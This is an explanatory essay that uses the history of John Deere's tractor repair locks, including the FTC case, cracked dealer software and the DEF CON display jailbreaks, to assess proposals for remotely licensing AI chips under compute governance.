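# What the Fight over Tractor Software Locks Suggests about Remote Licences for AI Chips

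## Why tractors are compared with AI chips

Modern tractors and combine harvesters run on software, and their makers have used it to decide who may finish a repair. The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by farmers suing Deere & Company, the largest US maker of farm machinery, describes a combine owner who hired an independent shop to replace a faulty moisture meter, the sensor that measures how wet the grain is. The owner then had to wait for an authorised Deere dealer to approve the new part with Deere's software, and had to pay for the visit. The farmers alleged that after certain parts are replaced, a machine will not work at all until it receives a code that only a dealer can supply. Deere agreed to settle the case in 2026.

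Some AI policy researchers have proposed a related lock for the chips that train and run advanced AI systems. A chip in a data centre would work normally only while it held a valid licence issued from outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a licence that allows a set number of calculations. Once the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows severely until an authority grants more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a licence with an expiry date, which amounts to a remote off-switch.

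Buyers of software-locked tractors and remotely licensed AI chips pay for hardware, but someone else keeps some control over whether it works. A tractor's repair lock matters only when something breaks, so its owner may not encounter it for years, whereas a licensed chip in perfect working order would stop if nobody renewed its licence. Tractors are useful as evidence mostly because their locks have a longer history. Deere has had a software tool for dealers since about 1999, and farmers, courts and legislatures have had time to react to it, while licensed AI chips have no such history.

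### Firmware, signatures and two kinds of licence

Firmware is software inside a device that controls how its hardware behaves. In a tractor, it runs on small computers called controllers, or electronic control units (ECUs), each of which manages one system, such as the engine. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, counted 6.3 million controllers on about 1.8 million Deere farm machines in the United States. A modern tractor cannot move without firmware, and AI chips depend on firmware too.

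A digital signature lets a device check where a file came from. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a short tag from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. In a sound scheme, nobody can produce a valid tag without the private key, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail.

Secure boot applies this check every time a device starts. A small program that the manufacturer has permanently built into the chip checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. If a check fails, the device refuses to load the software. This protects the owner against malicious firmware planted by strangers, but it also blocks firmware that the owner has written or altered, because the owner doesn't have the private key needed to sign it. Whoever holds that key still decides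 what the device will run after it is sold. A remote licence would be a signed file, and secure boot would stop the owner from loading firmware that skips the licence check.

Owning a machine is legally different from holding a licence to its software. In 2015 Deere told the US Copyright Office that a tractor buyer gets only "an implied license for the life of the vehicle" to operate it. In 2016, according to the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, Deere issued a written licence that forbids customers to access, reverse-engineer or modify the embedded software, and that Deere may terminate if they break a material term. Ryan Talley, a Californian farmer, took the opposite view in MPR News' *DIY tractor repair runs afoul of copyright law* (2015), saying that "when you purchase a tractor, you own the tractor."

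Danny Wood, who farms in northeastern Colorado, had bought a used Steiger 370 tractor that had cost $300,000. When it broke down in the spring of 2022, he could not restart it until a technician came to enter some code. "It's more like we are renting it than buying it," he said in *Farmers are outraged that manufacturers won’t let them fix machines* (Bedayn, 2023). That Associated Press report put the delay at three days and the charge at $950. KSUT's *Colorado farmers and ranchers haven’t been able to repair their own equipment* (2023) gives four days and nearly $10,000, and it's not clear how to reconcile the figures.

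The word "licence" has two meanings here. Deere's software licence is a legal text, and the company may have to go to court to enforce it against an unwilling customer. A remote licence for an AI chip would be a data file that the chip checks for itself. If the check failed, the chip would stay stopped while its owner argued even an excellent legal case. Tractor repair locks also take effect automatically, and most of the anger seems to come from this. iFixit, which publishes free repair manuals and campaigns on the issue, says farmers' biggest repair complaint is that machines get stuck in "limp mode", a state of sharply reduced power, when someone finishes a repair without a manufacturer's code.

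### The right to repair and the parties to the tractor conflict

Right to repair is the principle that owners should be free to fix what they own or hire anyone they like to fix it. Its supporters also want manufacturers to supply parts, manuals and software tools on fair terms, because the freedom to repair is of little use without them. The campaign extends to phones, cars and wheelchairs. The principle is now law in some places, and in 2023 Colorado passed the first US right-to-repair law for farm equipment.

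Deere is at the centre of the tractor conflict because of its size. The farmers' lawyers put its share at about 55% of the US market for large tractors and 63% for combines, and alleged that its main competitors restrict repairs in similar ways. Deere's dealers are separate businesses that sell its machines and carry out the repairs that software locks prevent others from doing. A dealers' representative in Colorado objected that the industry had invested heavily in training technicians and was now expected to hand over the results. Manufacturers argue that open access would expose trade secrets and help farmers to raise engine power illegally or bypass pollution controls. Deere also lists safety, data security and resale value among its reasons for opposing changes to its software.

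Farmers, independent repairers (businesses that are not authorised dealers) and a coalition of campaigners are on the other side. In March 2022 the National Farmers Union, six state farmers' unions, the consumer group U.S. PIRG, iFixit and others filed Fairmark Partners' *Complaint requesting investigation and action to enjoin unfair methods of competition* (2022) with the FTC. The American Farm Bureau Federation took a different approach and signed a voluntary agreement with Deere in January 2023. Legislators did not always vote as their constituents wanted. Wood's representative, Richard Holtorf, a farmer, said he sympathised but voted against the Colorado bill.

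The FTC and five states sued Deere in 2025. The July 2026 settlement requires Deere to offer farmers and independent repairers the repair resources it gives its dealers for ten years, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Secures Settlement with Deere & Company* (2026). Deere now says in *Repair Your Equipment. Your Way. Get the Facts* that customers can already reprogram their machines themselves with a newer tool.

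### Why anyone would control a chip after its sale

The case for governing AI through hardware starts from the fact that hardware is hard to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power, or "compute", is a better point of control than data or algorithms, which spread easily. Large-scale AI development often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and regulators can measure how much computing the chips do. A small number of firms also dominate several key steps in making them.

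Much of this leverage weakens once a chip has left the seller. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got round the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, roughly the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers. The number is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes, and researchers have to model the rest. But the route is well understood. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each handover. With a working licence, a diverted chip would stop when its permission ran out, so smugglers could no longer sell chips that run indefinitely.

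Post-sale control might also let some buyers have chips they could not otherwise get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the US government has extended restrictions to several countries for fear that chips sold there would end up in Chinese hands. Many buyers in those countries would want a way to prove that they are keeping to the terms of sale, and accepting a lock could be a condition of getting the chips. Repair locks on tractors gave farmers no comparable benefit.

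A separate motive is the fear of dangerous training runs, the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models. The target could be a domestic company that owns its chips legally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a developer might need a licence for a very large run and receive it after passing an audit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and proposes a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt compute-intensive development on hardware already in use. Export controls cannot do this because they only limit which chips go where. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) instead argues for a chip that runs AI at full speed and slows only when needed.

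Sastry and colleagues are cautious about these mechanisms and disagree widely among themselves about which would be desirable. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and some small specialised models could be dangerous even without a large training run. Controls on compute can also leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever operates them. They advise exempting small-scale computing and adding procedural safeguards to any control.

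Remote licences for AI chips are still a proposal, and no general rule requires them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, rates export controls as deployable now and hardware-enforced licensing as needing further research and development. The Chip Security Act, the measure nearest to becoming US law, is milder. It would require exporters to provide a way to check whether a chip is somewhere it should not be, such as a location signal or periodic inspection, but not a way to stop the chip from working. As of mid-November 2026, legislators were still negotiating over the act as part of the annual defence bill, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

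The Semiconductor Industry Association has objected even to the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that staff at Nvidia, a chip designer and member of the association, privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

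### Durability, legitimacy and the limits of the comparison

The tractor record bears on two questions about such licences, their durability and their legitimacy. Durability is how long a lock keeps working against owners who want to remove it. A lock can fail technically, when someone finds a way round it, or politically, when a court or legislature forces its holder to open it. Legitimacy is whether the people bound by a lock, and the public, accept that its holder has the right to use it. A lock that loses its legitimacy may not last, however good the engineering. The FTC alleged that outside toolmakers such as Bosch could not develop the ability to reprogram Deere's controllers. If so, that part of the lock held up well technically in the same years that Colorado legislated against it and the FTC went to court.

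How much of this applies to AI chips depends first on who controls the lock. Deere designed the machine, controlled the repair tool and sold the spare parts. The FTC quoted a Deere executive as saying that with a machine in the dealer's shop "we can control the parts going on the machine". AI chip licences might instead be controlled by a government agency or an international body, with no parts business to protect. But the chip's maker would still have to build the mechanism, so a company with its own commercial interests could keep some control.

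Tractor repair locks and AI chip licences differ less clearly in purpose than they seem to. Repair locks brought in money, while chip licences are supposed to serve public safety or national security. But Deere also defended its restrictions on public grounds, including safety and clean air, and the FTC called those concerns a pretext. People bound by a chip licence could come to suspect a pretext too, for instance that a safety rule was really meant to protect one country's industry. A public purpose will probably help a lock's reputation only as long as people believe in it.

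Chip licences would also bind different people than tractor locks do. Farmers wanted to use their machines for what the manufacturer had sold them for, and they are voters whose local representatives had to listen to them. A chip licence would bind AI companies, which can lobby, and perhaps foreign governments, which have no vote in Washington but can retaliate or invest in their own chips. It would also bind smugglers, whose complaints nobody needs to answer. Sympathy for Danny Wood is therefore weak evidence that any of these groups would get the same.

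Tractors and AI chips also differ in how many buyers they have. Deere's 1.8 million machines are spread over farms across the country. AI chips are very numerous too, as the smuggling estimate alone shows, but the ones that matter most for training advanced models work together by the thousand in large data centres. A licensing authority could therefore deal directly with a fairly short list of major operators. Each operator would also have far more money and engineering talent for defeating a lock than any farmer had.

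## How tractor software locks work

### One repair, from failed sensor to new controller

A large tractor or combine can have more than 20 controllers, which take readings from many more sensors. One combine can carry up to 125 sensors, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The group cites equipment experts who say that the sensors and their networks now fail more often than anything else on the machine.

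If one of those sensors fails during harvest, the controller that reads it detects a missing or implausible signal and stores a diagnostic trouble code, a number that identifies the fault. For some faults the controller also cuts engine power, either to protect the engine or because pollution rules require it, and the machine may slow to a crawl or stop.

The owner then has to find out what the code means and who can fix the fault. The FTC's complaint cites an examination of trouble codes on 14 families of Deere machines that found 2,958 codes only a dealer could resolve. Only 185, about 6%, came with a message to contact a dealer. A farmer could therefore spend a day on a repair, or pay an independent repairer to attempt it, before finding out that only a dealer could finish the job.

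Some faults need only a new part and a cleared code. The repair lock applies to faults that require reprogramming, where the failed part is a controller, or a sensor or valve that Deere has tied to one. A new controller lacks the firmware for that particular machine. To install it, a dealer's technician connects a laptop, enters the machine's serial number and downloads the customised firmware, which Deere calls a "payload file", from Deere's server. The laptop then installs the file on the controller. The technician may also have to calibrate the controller, run a test and clear the stored codes. The new part will not work properly until the file is installed. Even a new transmission can need approval, according to the farmers' complaint in *Lloyd Family Farms v. Deere* (2022).

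In *Service Obstructor*, O'Reilly (2023), who then ran U.S. PIRG's repair campaign, compares this to installing the driver that lets a computer communicate with a printer. The comparison helps show that the need for a file is not a lock in itself, since any company's controller would need firmware before it could do anything. But anyone can download a printer driver, and only dealers could load Deere's files. O'Reilly and the FTC both point out that loading a file doesn't let the technician read or alter the source code. That weakens the argument that letting farmers load files would let them tamper with their engines.

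Technicians reprogrammed Deere farm machines 1.8 million times worldwide in the year to June 2023, according to the FTC. The figure includes times they reinstalled software on old controllers, so it overstates the number of new parts that needed approval. Still, reprogramming was a routine part of dealers' work.

### What Deere's tools let dealers and customers do

Service ADVISOR is the program on the technician's laptop. With the dealer version, a technician can read and clear trouble codes, run diagnostic tests, and calibrate and reprogram controllers. It also gives access to the database of Deere's Dealer Technical Assistance Center (DTAC), where company engineers publish fixes for problems dealers have reported, and to a help desk for problems that nobody has solved yet.

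The database matters because some faults are discovered only after a model has gone on sale. Jared Wilson, a farmer interviewed for U.S. PIRG's *Why Farmers Need Right to Repair* (2022), said that a dealer's technician hadn't checked DTAC and so missed a notice about a known problem. Wilson, who had no access to DTAC himself, ended up jiggling a wiring harness every eight to ten hours to get the tractor to run an exhaust-cleaning cycle.

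Deere released a customer version for farm machinery in 2017 and at first sold it only through dealers. The FTC alleged that dealers were slow to promote it because they feared losing repair work. In May 2022 Deere began selling it on its own website. A first-year subscription cost $3,160. Customers could use it to look up codes and manuals, but could not reprogram anything and had no access to DTAC.

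In February 2023 O'Reilly and other repair advocates took two laptops to a farm, one with the dealer version of the software and one with the customer version, and plugged both into the same John Deere tractor. For one stored engine code, the dealer version explained that the tank of diesel exhaust fluid, which the pollution controls use up, was giving a slightly low reading. The customer version omitted this explanation. The dealer version also linked straight to the full troubleshooting procedure. When the testers searched the electronic manual for the code instead, they got three results with the same description, and only the third led to that procedure.

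O'Reilly connects this missing explanation to the case of Kevin Anderson, a Maryland farmer. In 2021, Anderson's nephew let a tractor run out of exhaust fluid, and it lost power as designed. The nephew refilled the tank, but the tractor would not start until a dealer cleared the code. Anderson paid $500 to haul it to the dealership and went without it for two to three days. O'Reilly argues that with the dealer's information the nephew could have refilled the tank in time. That seems optimistic, since few drivers use a diagnostic laptop while working in the field. The stronger complaint is that the tractor stayed locked after the nephew fixed the problem.

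The test covered one tractor, and an expert who regularly used the dealer version helped choose the most telling examples. But Deere had acknowledged the main gaps in November 2022, when its own magazine, which O'Reilly quotes, told readers that the customer version lacked software updates, remote functions and DTAC solutions.

The biggest of those gaps closed on 31 July 2025, when John Deere (2025) launched Operations Center PRO Service, which lets customers install the software when they replace a controller. The service replaced the customer version of Service ADVISOR, which Deere planned to phase out over the following year, according to Waldschmidt's (2025) *Deere Launches Operations Center Pro Service for Equipment Self-Repair*. A licence starts at $195 per machine a year (Compact Equipment, *John Deere Introduces Operations Center PRO Service*). At that price, only a farm with 17 or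 more machines would pay more than it had for the first year of the old tool.

Owners load the files by cable or, for some controllers, through the machine's 4G modem. According to John Deere's *Access all the tools you need*, customers in June 2026 still could not reprogram certain planters and air seeders, or machines with controllers made by Liebherr, an outside supplier. They also could not use the override for faults in one of the main pollution controls. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which contains the terms of the July settlement, gave Deere until 1 August to add the planters and seeders, and until 31 December 2026 to open the rest of the DTAC solutions and let customers reprogram machines offline.

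PRO Service changed who could finish a repair, but Deere kept control of the files. A new controller still needs a payload file from Deere, and whoever loads it needs a user account and a current licence. Farmers have much less to complain about when anyone can buy access, but they still depend on Deere to keep selling it. This is partly why the settlement's ten-year term matters.

### Four locks and what each one needs

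News stories about "locked" tractors often mix up four controls. They are easiest to tell apart by what each one needs in order to work.

| Lock | What it needs | When it takes effect | Live signal to the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair lock | Parts that depend on the maker's files, and a restricted tool to load them | After a fault or a change of parts | No, a cable will do |
| Paid feature lock | A limit set in the firmware | All the time, until the owner pays | No |
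| Anti-theft immobiliser | A coded key or PIN, and a reader on the machine | At each start | No |
| Remote disablement | A modem, network coverage, an authorised sender and firmware that acts on the command | Whenever someone sends the command | Yes |

A paid feature lock blocks something that the hardware can already do. There is little evidence of one on Deere tractors. An anonymous account on the Rossmann Group wiki describes farmers who buy a smaller tractor and fit a device that changes the engine's fuel settings to get more power. The writer believes Deere objects because it wants to sell them the more expensive model, and compares this with Intel preventing owners of cheap processors from running them faster. But the writer also acknowledges that extra power means extra heat, so a limit could also protect the engine.

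Immobilisers mostly benefit the owner. Deere has fitted them as standard to its tractors in the UK and Ireland since 2011, according to Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer. The key contains a transponder, a small radio tag unique to that tractor, so another Deere key will turn in the ignition but won't start the engine. In 2019 Deere added a PIN lock to its in-cab displays and satellite receivers, which thieves often target. An owner who forgets the PIN can keep working for up to 72 hours and can get a master code from Deere's website.

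An immobiliser can still hinder a repair, and the 2026 settlement requires Deere to let owners and independent repairers reset one when the work needs it.

Remote disablement depends on the cellular link, which Deere calls JDLink. John Deere's *Service ADVISOR Remote* describes how dealers use the link to read trouble codes and send software updates without visiting the farm. A link that can deliver new firmware could in principle deliver a command to stop, but this doesn't prove that Deere's machines have such a command. In 2019 JDLink's anti-theft functions, as Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer described them, did no more than message the owner if the machine left a set area or started up during a "curfew".

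A tractor that loses its signal should also keep running, because no command can reach it. A thief who removed the antenna before a shutdown command arrived might therefore be able to keep using the tractor. Disconnecting a licensed AI chip would not help a smuggler, because its licence would then run out.

### The machines taken from Melitopol

The best-known case of remote disablement comes from the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022 Russian troops looted Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol, taking 27 machines worth almost $5 million. Some of these travelled more than 700 miles to the village of Zakhan Yurt in Chechnya, according to their GPS units. An unnamed contact told CNN that once there, the thieves "could not even turn them on, because the harvesters were locked remotely."

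Almost all of this comes from one CNN report of 1 May 2022, and the account of the lockout comes from that one contact. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, identifies the source only as "a Ukrainian businessman". Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) includes a video of farm machines on lorries, but according to the video's Ukrainian caption they came from the Donetsk region. Melitopol is in Zaporizhzhia, so the video may show a different theft. The number of machines that stopped working is also unclear, because the figure of 27 covers everything the troops took and only some of it went to Chechnya. The contact said that the looters had found consultants in Russia to try to get round the lock, but it is not known whether they succeeded. The contact also said that the harvesters would bring in some money even as spare parts.

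Accounts also differ over who sent the command. Farm Equipment credits the dealership, while *Kill-Switch Tractors and Techno-Pessimism* (Fritts, 2022) credits Deere. When The Drive published *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022), the reports it had seen did not identify the sender, and Deere had not answered its questions. The dealership seems the most likely sender, since it had the motive and Deere's dealers have remote access to machines, but this is an inference.

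*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) is probably wrong to attribute the shutdown of the stolen harvesters to "VIN-locking", in which only authorised technicians can enter the codes needed to work on a machine. A repair lock of this kind could explain why the thieves had trouble getting the harvesters going again, but not how someone hundreds of miles away stopped the machines from starting.

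Even some of Deere's critics enjoyed the story. Hackaday, a technology site that had criticised Deere's software locks for years, called its article *For Once, the Long Arm of John Deere Presses the Right Button* (2022). John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, compared the case to the theft of a car, whose owner would naturally want to use its GPS and connectivity to get it back.

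Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, asked why the machines had a kill switch. As Fritts summarises the argument, Deere could not have known when it built them that Russian soldiers would steal them, so it must have installed the switch for some other reason. One obvious possibility is protection against theft in general, which a manufacturer could want without foreseeing a particular war. Whatever Deere's motive, Doctorow's worry is that a company that can switch off a thief's tractor can also switch off a customer's. The columnist in The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* was pleased by the story at first, but liked it less after considering this.

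Doctorow also argued that Deere's security was so poor that "even moderately skilled hackers" might be able to use the same tool. Kevin Kenney, a right-to-repair advocate, likewise saw a risk of sabotage to the food supply. Fulton was less worried, arguing that hackers could do serious damage only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers, and that even then they would have to attack farm by farm. That last point is hard to accept, because a central system that sends updates to many machines could presumably send them a harmful one too. No one in this exchange pointed to an actual attack.

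Much of the disagreement is about who controls the kill switch. The Melitopol machines apparently belonged to the dealer, Agrotek, so if Agrotek did disable them, it was protecting its own property from thieves. Fulton's car analogy fits that situation well, but it is much less relevant to a farmer whose paid-for tractor someone else can turn off. Melitopol provides no evidence that Deere has ever turned off a customer's tractor.

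### What the locks cost farmers

Campaigners often say that repair restrictions cost US farmers $4.2 billion a year. The figure comes from *Out to Pasture*, a 2023 report by O'Reilly for U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and combines $3 billion in downtime losses with $1.2 billion in excess repair costs. The group and the National Farmers Union surveyed 53 farmers in 14 states, who lost an average of $3,348 a year to downtime and repair restrictions. The $3 billion is based on the assumption that farmers across the country lose similar amounts, the news outlet FERN reported. Dividing $3 billion by $3,348 gives about 900,000 farms, roughly half the US total, so the estimate evidently leaves many out.

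Fifty-three farmers are too few to support a national total. A handful of very bad harvests could change the average a lot, and a large grain farm with several combines can lose more than a small one. Both organisations were also campaigning for repair laws, so farmers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. In the same survey, 53% said they had lost crops to downtime after a breakdown. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

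The effect of the locks is also hard to separate from other causes of delay. Scott Blubaugh, president of the Oklahoma Farmers Union, said a dealer told him it could not fix his broken tractor for nine months. Open software might have let someone else fix it sooner, but not if the dealer was waiting for a part. O'Reilly acknowledged that farmers were still dealing with supply problems from the pandemic.

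Rising repair bills are weak evidence for the same reason. U.S. PIRG Education Fund found in government data that repair costs for corn and soybean growers had nearly doubled over two decades. Investigate Midwest's *Cost to repair farm equipment rose 50% in the last three years* (2024) reported a much faster recent increase and named inflation as one cause. Deere's restrictions began long before that increase, so they can't explain much of it. In an earlier survey of 74 farmers, which O'Reilly also reported, 92% thought they could save money with better access to independent repair or by doing all their repairs themselves. The survey is a useful measure of opinion, but it doesn't show how much they would save.

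The evidence on hourly rates is better, because some of it comes from Deere. Its dealers generally charged between $130 and $200 an hour in 2024, according to the FTC, and often added the technician's travel time. In an internal Deere analysis cited in the complaint, independent repairers' average rates matched or exceeded dealers' in only two states. Farmers in the 2023 survey put the difference at $58.90 an hour. That adds about $236 to a four-hour job, which is small compared with the price of a combine or the value of a crop. A farmer in the middle of harvest probably loses more by waiting for a technician, since hail can destroy an entire crop overnight, as Blubaugh pointed out.

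## Cracked software, jailbreaks and the market for older tractors

### The trade in dealers' software

Some farmers and mechanics obtained the dealers' software without Deere's permission. In March 2017 Jason Koebler, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, looked for the people who supplied it, and he described the search in *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* (2017). To join one of the suppliers' members-only online forums, he had to buy a $25 dummy diagnostic part from another website. The seller then sent him a code that let him into the forum.

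Koebler found dozens of threads from farmers who wanted to repair or modify their tractors. Users told him that people in Poland, Ukraine and other parts of Eastern Europe had cracked much of the software, altering it to run without a valid licence. The most useful item was the dealer version of Service ADVISOR. Forum members also traded payload files, licence-key generators, drivers that let a laptop communicate with a tractor, and copies of the cable that connects the two, and some of this was free.

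Headlines about "Ukrainian firmware" were a little misleading, because most of these products ran on the laptop and not in the tractor. A cracked copy of Service ADVISOR was still Deere's own program. This may explain how the trade could exist when, as the FTC alleged, companies such as Bosch could not develop a tool to reprogram Deere's controllers. The crackers needed only one copy of a program that every Deere dealership used, and Bosch could hardly sell pirated copies of it. A licence for AI chips can avoid this weakness if its issuer keeps the signing key in one guarded place.

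At least one product went further than copying. TechPowerUp's *Jailbreaking American Tractors with Ukrainian Firmware* (2017) listed a $499 program that decrypted and re-encrypted payload files. Re-encrypting a file is mainly useful for loading a changed version, so some controllers probably accepted altered files. A properly implemented check of Deere's digital signature would have rejected them. Encryption alone protects less, because the laptop or controller needs a key to read the file, and in many schemes anyone who extracts that key can also write new files.

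TechPowerUp also priced a key generator at $99 and a cable at about $80, which brings the kit to about $678. Kevin Kenney, the right-to-repair advocate, told Motherboard that Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, to send a technician to authorise a part. The kit therefore cost slightly less than two one-hour visits. A mechanic who used the same kit on many customers' machines could save much more.

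Mechanics seem to have been important buyers. One Nebraska farmer who also repaired other people's machines told Motherboard that a customer might be 40 miles from the nearest dealership but only a mile from him. Koebler said in GBH's *Nebraska Farmers Are Relying on Ukrainian Hackers to Fix Their Tractors* (2017) that he had heard from repairers in Virginia, South Carolina and across the mid-Atlantic states. Anyone nearby who could do the work became "the go-to person". So a farmer could benefit from cracked software without visiting a forum, or perhaps without knowing that the mechanic used it.

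Buyers of cracked software had to trust a program from an anonymous seller that could rewrite the firmware in an expensive machine. *American farmers install Ukrainian firmware on their tractors* (2017), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warned that they could also lose the manufacturer's warranty. An exemption from US copyright law let owners alter a tractor's software to repair it, but it was unclear whether this covered downloading a cracked copy of Deere's program. Deere's 2016 licence also forbade modification, so even a farmer covered by the exemption could be in breach of contract.

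The forums also offered products that were not for repairs, such as programs that changed a tractor's speed limit. Tools for editing payload files can also help owners disable pollution controls. Deere told Motherboard that modifications by unqualified people could endanger machines and customers and break environmental rules, which was a fair concern about some of the goods. But when Koebler asked about the black market, Deere answered that customers could already maintain and repair their equipment with manuals and "other resources". Gay Gordon-Byrne, the head of the Repair Association, a trade group that campaigns for repair laws, said some members had repeatedly tried to buy Deere's diagnostic tools and the company had turned them away.

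One seller of cracked copies, who used the name Decryptor Tuning, told Koebler that companies like Deere should have to give away the software their dealers use, even though that would have put such sellers out of business.

Much less is known about the trade after 2017. In *Farmers Are Having to Hack Their Own Tractors Just to Make Repairs*, Schrader (2021) reported that it still ran through paid, invitation-only forums. Her account relies on the news site Freethink and lists nearly the same goods as Koebler's, so it may only repeat his findings. In *My Experience with John Deere Service Advisor 5.4*, a 2025 post on a tractor forum, a new member called johncatzca praised a version of the software that worked entirely offline. It was the account's only post and looks like an advertisement, though johncatzca didn't say whether the copy was licensed.

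Farmers must have had less financial reason to buy cracked copies after Deere launched PRO Service in July 2025. A farmer with one tractor could buy three years of the service for what the 2017 kit had cost. Some customers may still have preferred cracked copies for offline use, since PRO Service launched without offline reprogramming.

### Flaws in Deere's online systems

Sick Codes is the pseudonym of an Australian security researcher who lives in Asia. He began looking at Deere in early 2021 after a colleague told him that farmers could send files to their machines through the company's website. His search for the "Ukrainian Software" he had heard about led him to Kenney.

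Sick Codes found the first flaw in a few minutes. Deere's sign-up page let anyone check whether a username existed, without logging in and as often as they liked. *Leaky John Deere API's* (Sick Codes, 2021) describes trying the names of 1,000 large US companies and finding that 192 were taken. A second, more serious flaw revealed the owner's name and address when he entered a machine's serial number. He had copied serial numbers for new combines from a public sales website, and he confirmed that one of the results was a real farm.

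Deere fixed the second flaw in less than 72 hours, and Sick Codes praised its engineers for it. But he had struggled to report the flaws, because the company had no programme for outsiders who found security problems. The staff who ran its Twitter account asked him to email the report to the social media team. Deere then invited him to a private reporting programme it had created the same day. He was the only researcher in it, and it did not allow him to publish, so he left and published his findings. Deere told Motherboard that the flaws had put no personal information at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the owner's details he had seen.

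In August 2021 he presented a larger set of findings at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference. Ten researchers, including Kenney, had worked on them without pay. *Being "root" on two Agriculture Companies (in Good Faith)* (Sick Codes, 2021) lists eleven entries for Deere and three for its competitor Case New Holland. The most serious claim was that the team had obtained a signing certificate for the system Deere's staff used to log in. He said they could have used it to log in as any user and change or destroy anything in Operations Center, Deere's online service for managing farm data and machines.

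He also said at the conference that they could "run any farm off the road". Deere told Vice that none of the problems had given access to customer or dealer accounts or would have affected machines in use. The two sides still disagree about the accounts, but Sick Codes largely conceded the point about machines, later writing to a reader that "None of the bugs we reported were in the machines." Earlier in the year he had tried to plant a script in one of Deere's sample data files and upload it to the website, but this hadn't worked. The findings were a serious problem for Deere's data security, but they did not remove the repair lock.

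Deere and Case had fixed all the reported flaws by the time Sick Codes published them, and at least one reader was furious. An anonymous commenter on his website wrote that some of the bugs had let "folks like us" get round Deere's authorised repairs. The claim cannot be checked, and Sick Codes doubted it, but it describes a real conflict. When a security researcher reports a flaw, the manufacturer can fix it, and an owner who was using that flaw to repair a tractor can no longer do so. Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*, citing his interview with Wired, reported that such complaints from farmers and campaigners led to his next project. He wanted to "actually prove to farmers that they can root the devices", which means taking full control of their software.

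### The 2022 jailbreak

Sick Codes returned to DEF CON on 13 August 2022 with a talk called *Hacking The Farm*. He presented a jailbreak of a John Deere display, the touchscreen in the cab that the driver uses to control the tractor and its equipment. A jailbreak removes the manufacturer's restrictions on a device's software.

He worked for months on two display models, the 2630 and the 4240, and spent thousands of dollars of his own money on displays. He first found a way to get dealer-level access, which gave him more than 1.5 gigabytes of logs meant for technicians. To get further, he had to open the display and solder components onto its circuit board, which was slow and easy to get wrong. This gave him root access, meaning complete control of the display's operating system. He demonstrated it by playing a version of the video game *Doom*, set in a cornfield, on the screen.

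He said in iTnews' *Oh Deere* that with root access he could edit databases and exchange messages with the network that connects the tractor's controllers. He could also wipe the record of how many hours the machine had run, which has no obvious purpose in a repair but would be very useful to someone selling a worn-out tractor.

The jailbreak opened only one of the tractor's many computers. A Deere representative told SDxCentral (2022) that the company locked down its software more tightly the closer it was to the machine. Nobody outside Deere appears to have tested that claim in this case, but nothing in the reports of the talk contradicts it. Sick Codes showed that he could send messages to the controllers' network, but he isn't reported to have loaded new firmware onto an engine controller, which is the step a farmer with a failed part needs. The Conversation's *Liberate the tractors*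 therefore overstated the jailbreak by describing it as "enabling farmers to repair or retune their equipment" without Deere.

Few farmers would have wanted to repeat the jailbreak in any case. Sick Codes's demonstration involved a soldering iron, though he said that someone could build a tool to make the process easier, according to Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know About the Recent John Deere Display Hack* (2022). He also thought that Deere might be able to block the method by encrypting everything stored on the display, though this would mean a major overhaul. He warned farmers that a jailbroken display was more exposed to other hackers.

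Deere responded that Sick Codes had needed "invasive/persistent physical access" and had taken the hardware apart, and that customers' machines had never been at risk. It added that no company can protect a device from a researcher with unlimited access and time. Sick Codes disputed only part of this. In Quartz's *Farmers want the right to jailbreak their John Deere tractors*, he said he had not reverse-engineered Deere's software but had written his own code on top of it.

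Deere's statement was a reasonable answer to fears of a remote attack, but it also conceded a serious weakness in the repair lock. Farmers have unlimited physical access to their own tractors, so the lock cannot keep a determined owner out for ever. The buyer of a licensed AI chip would also have the hardware, and might have a laboratory in which to work on breaking the lock.

### Buying a tractor without the lock

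A farmer who dislikes software locks can also buy a tractor that has none. Kris Folland, who farms in Minnesota, bought a 1979 John Deere and fitted it with automatic steering guided by satellite. The mathematician John D. Cook wrote about him in *Technology a la carte* (2020), which described a booming auction market for low-tech tractors. Cook did not consider Folland a Luddite, because he wanted satellite technology as well as a tractor he could repair himself. According to Cook, the old tractor cost about a tenth as much to buy and run as a new one.

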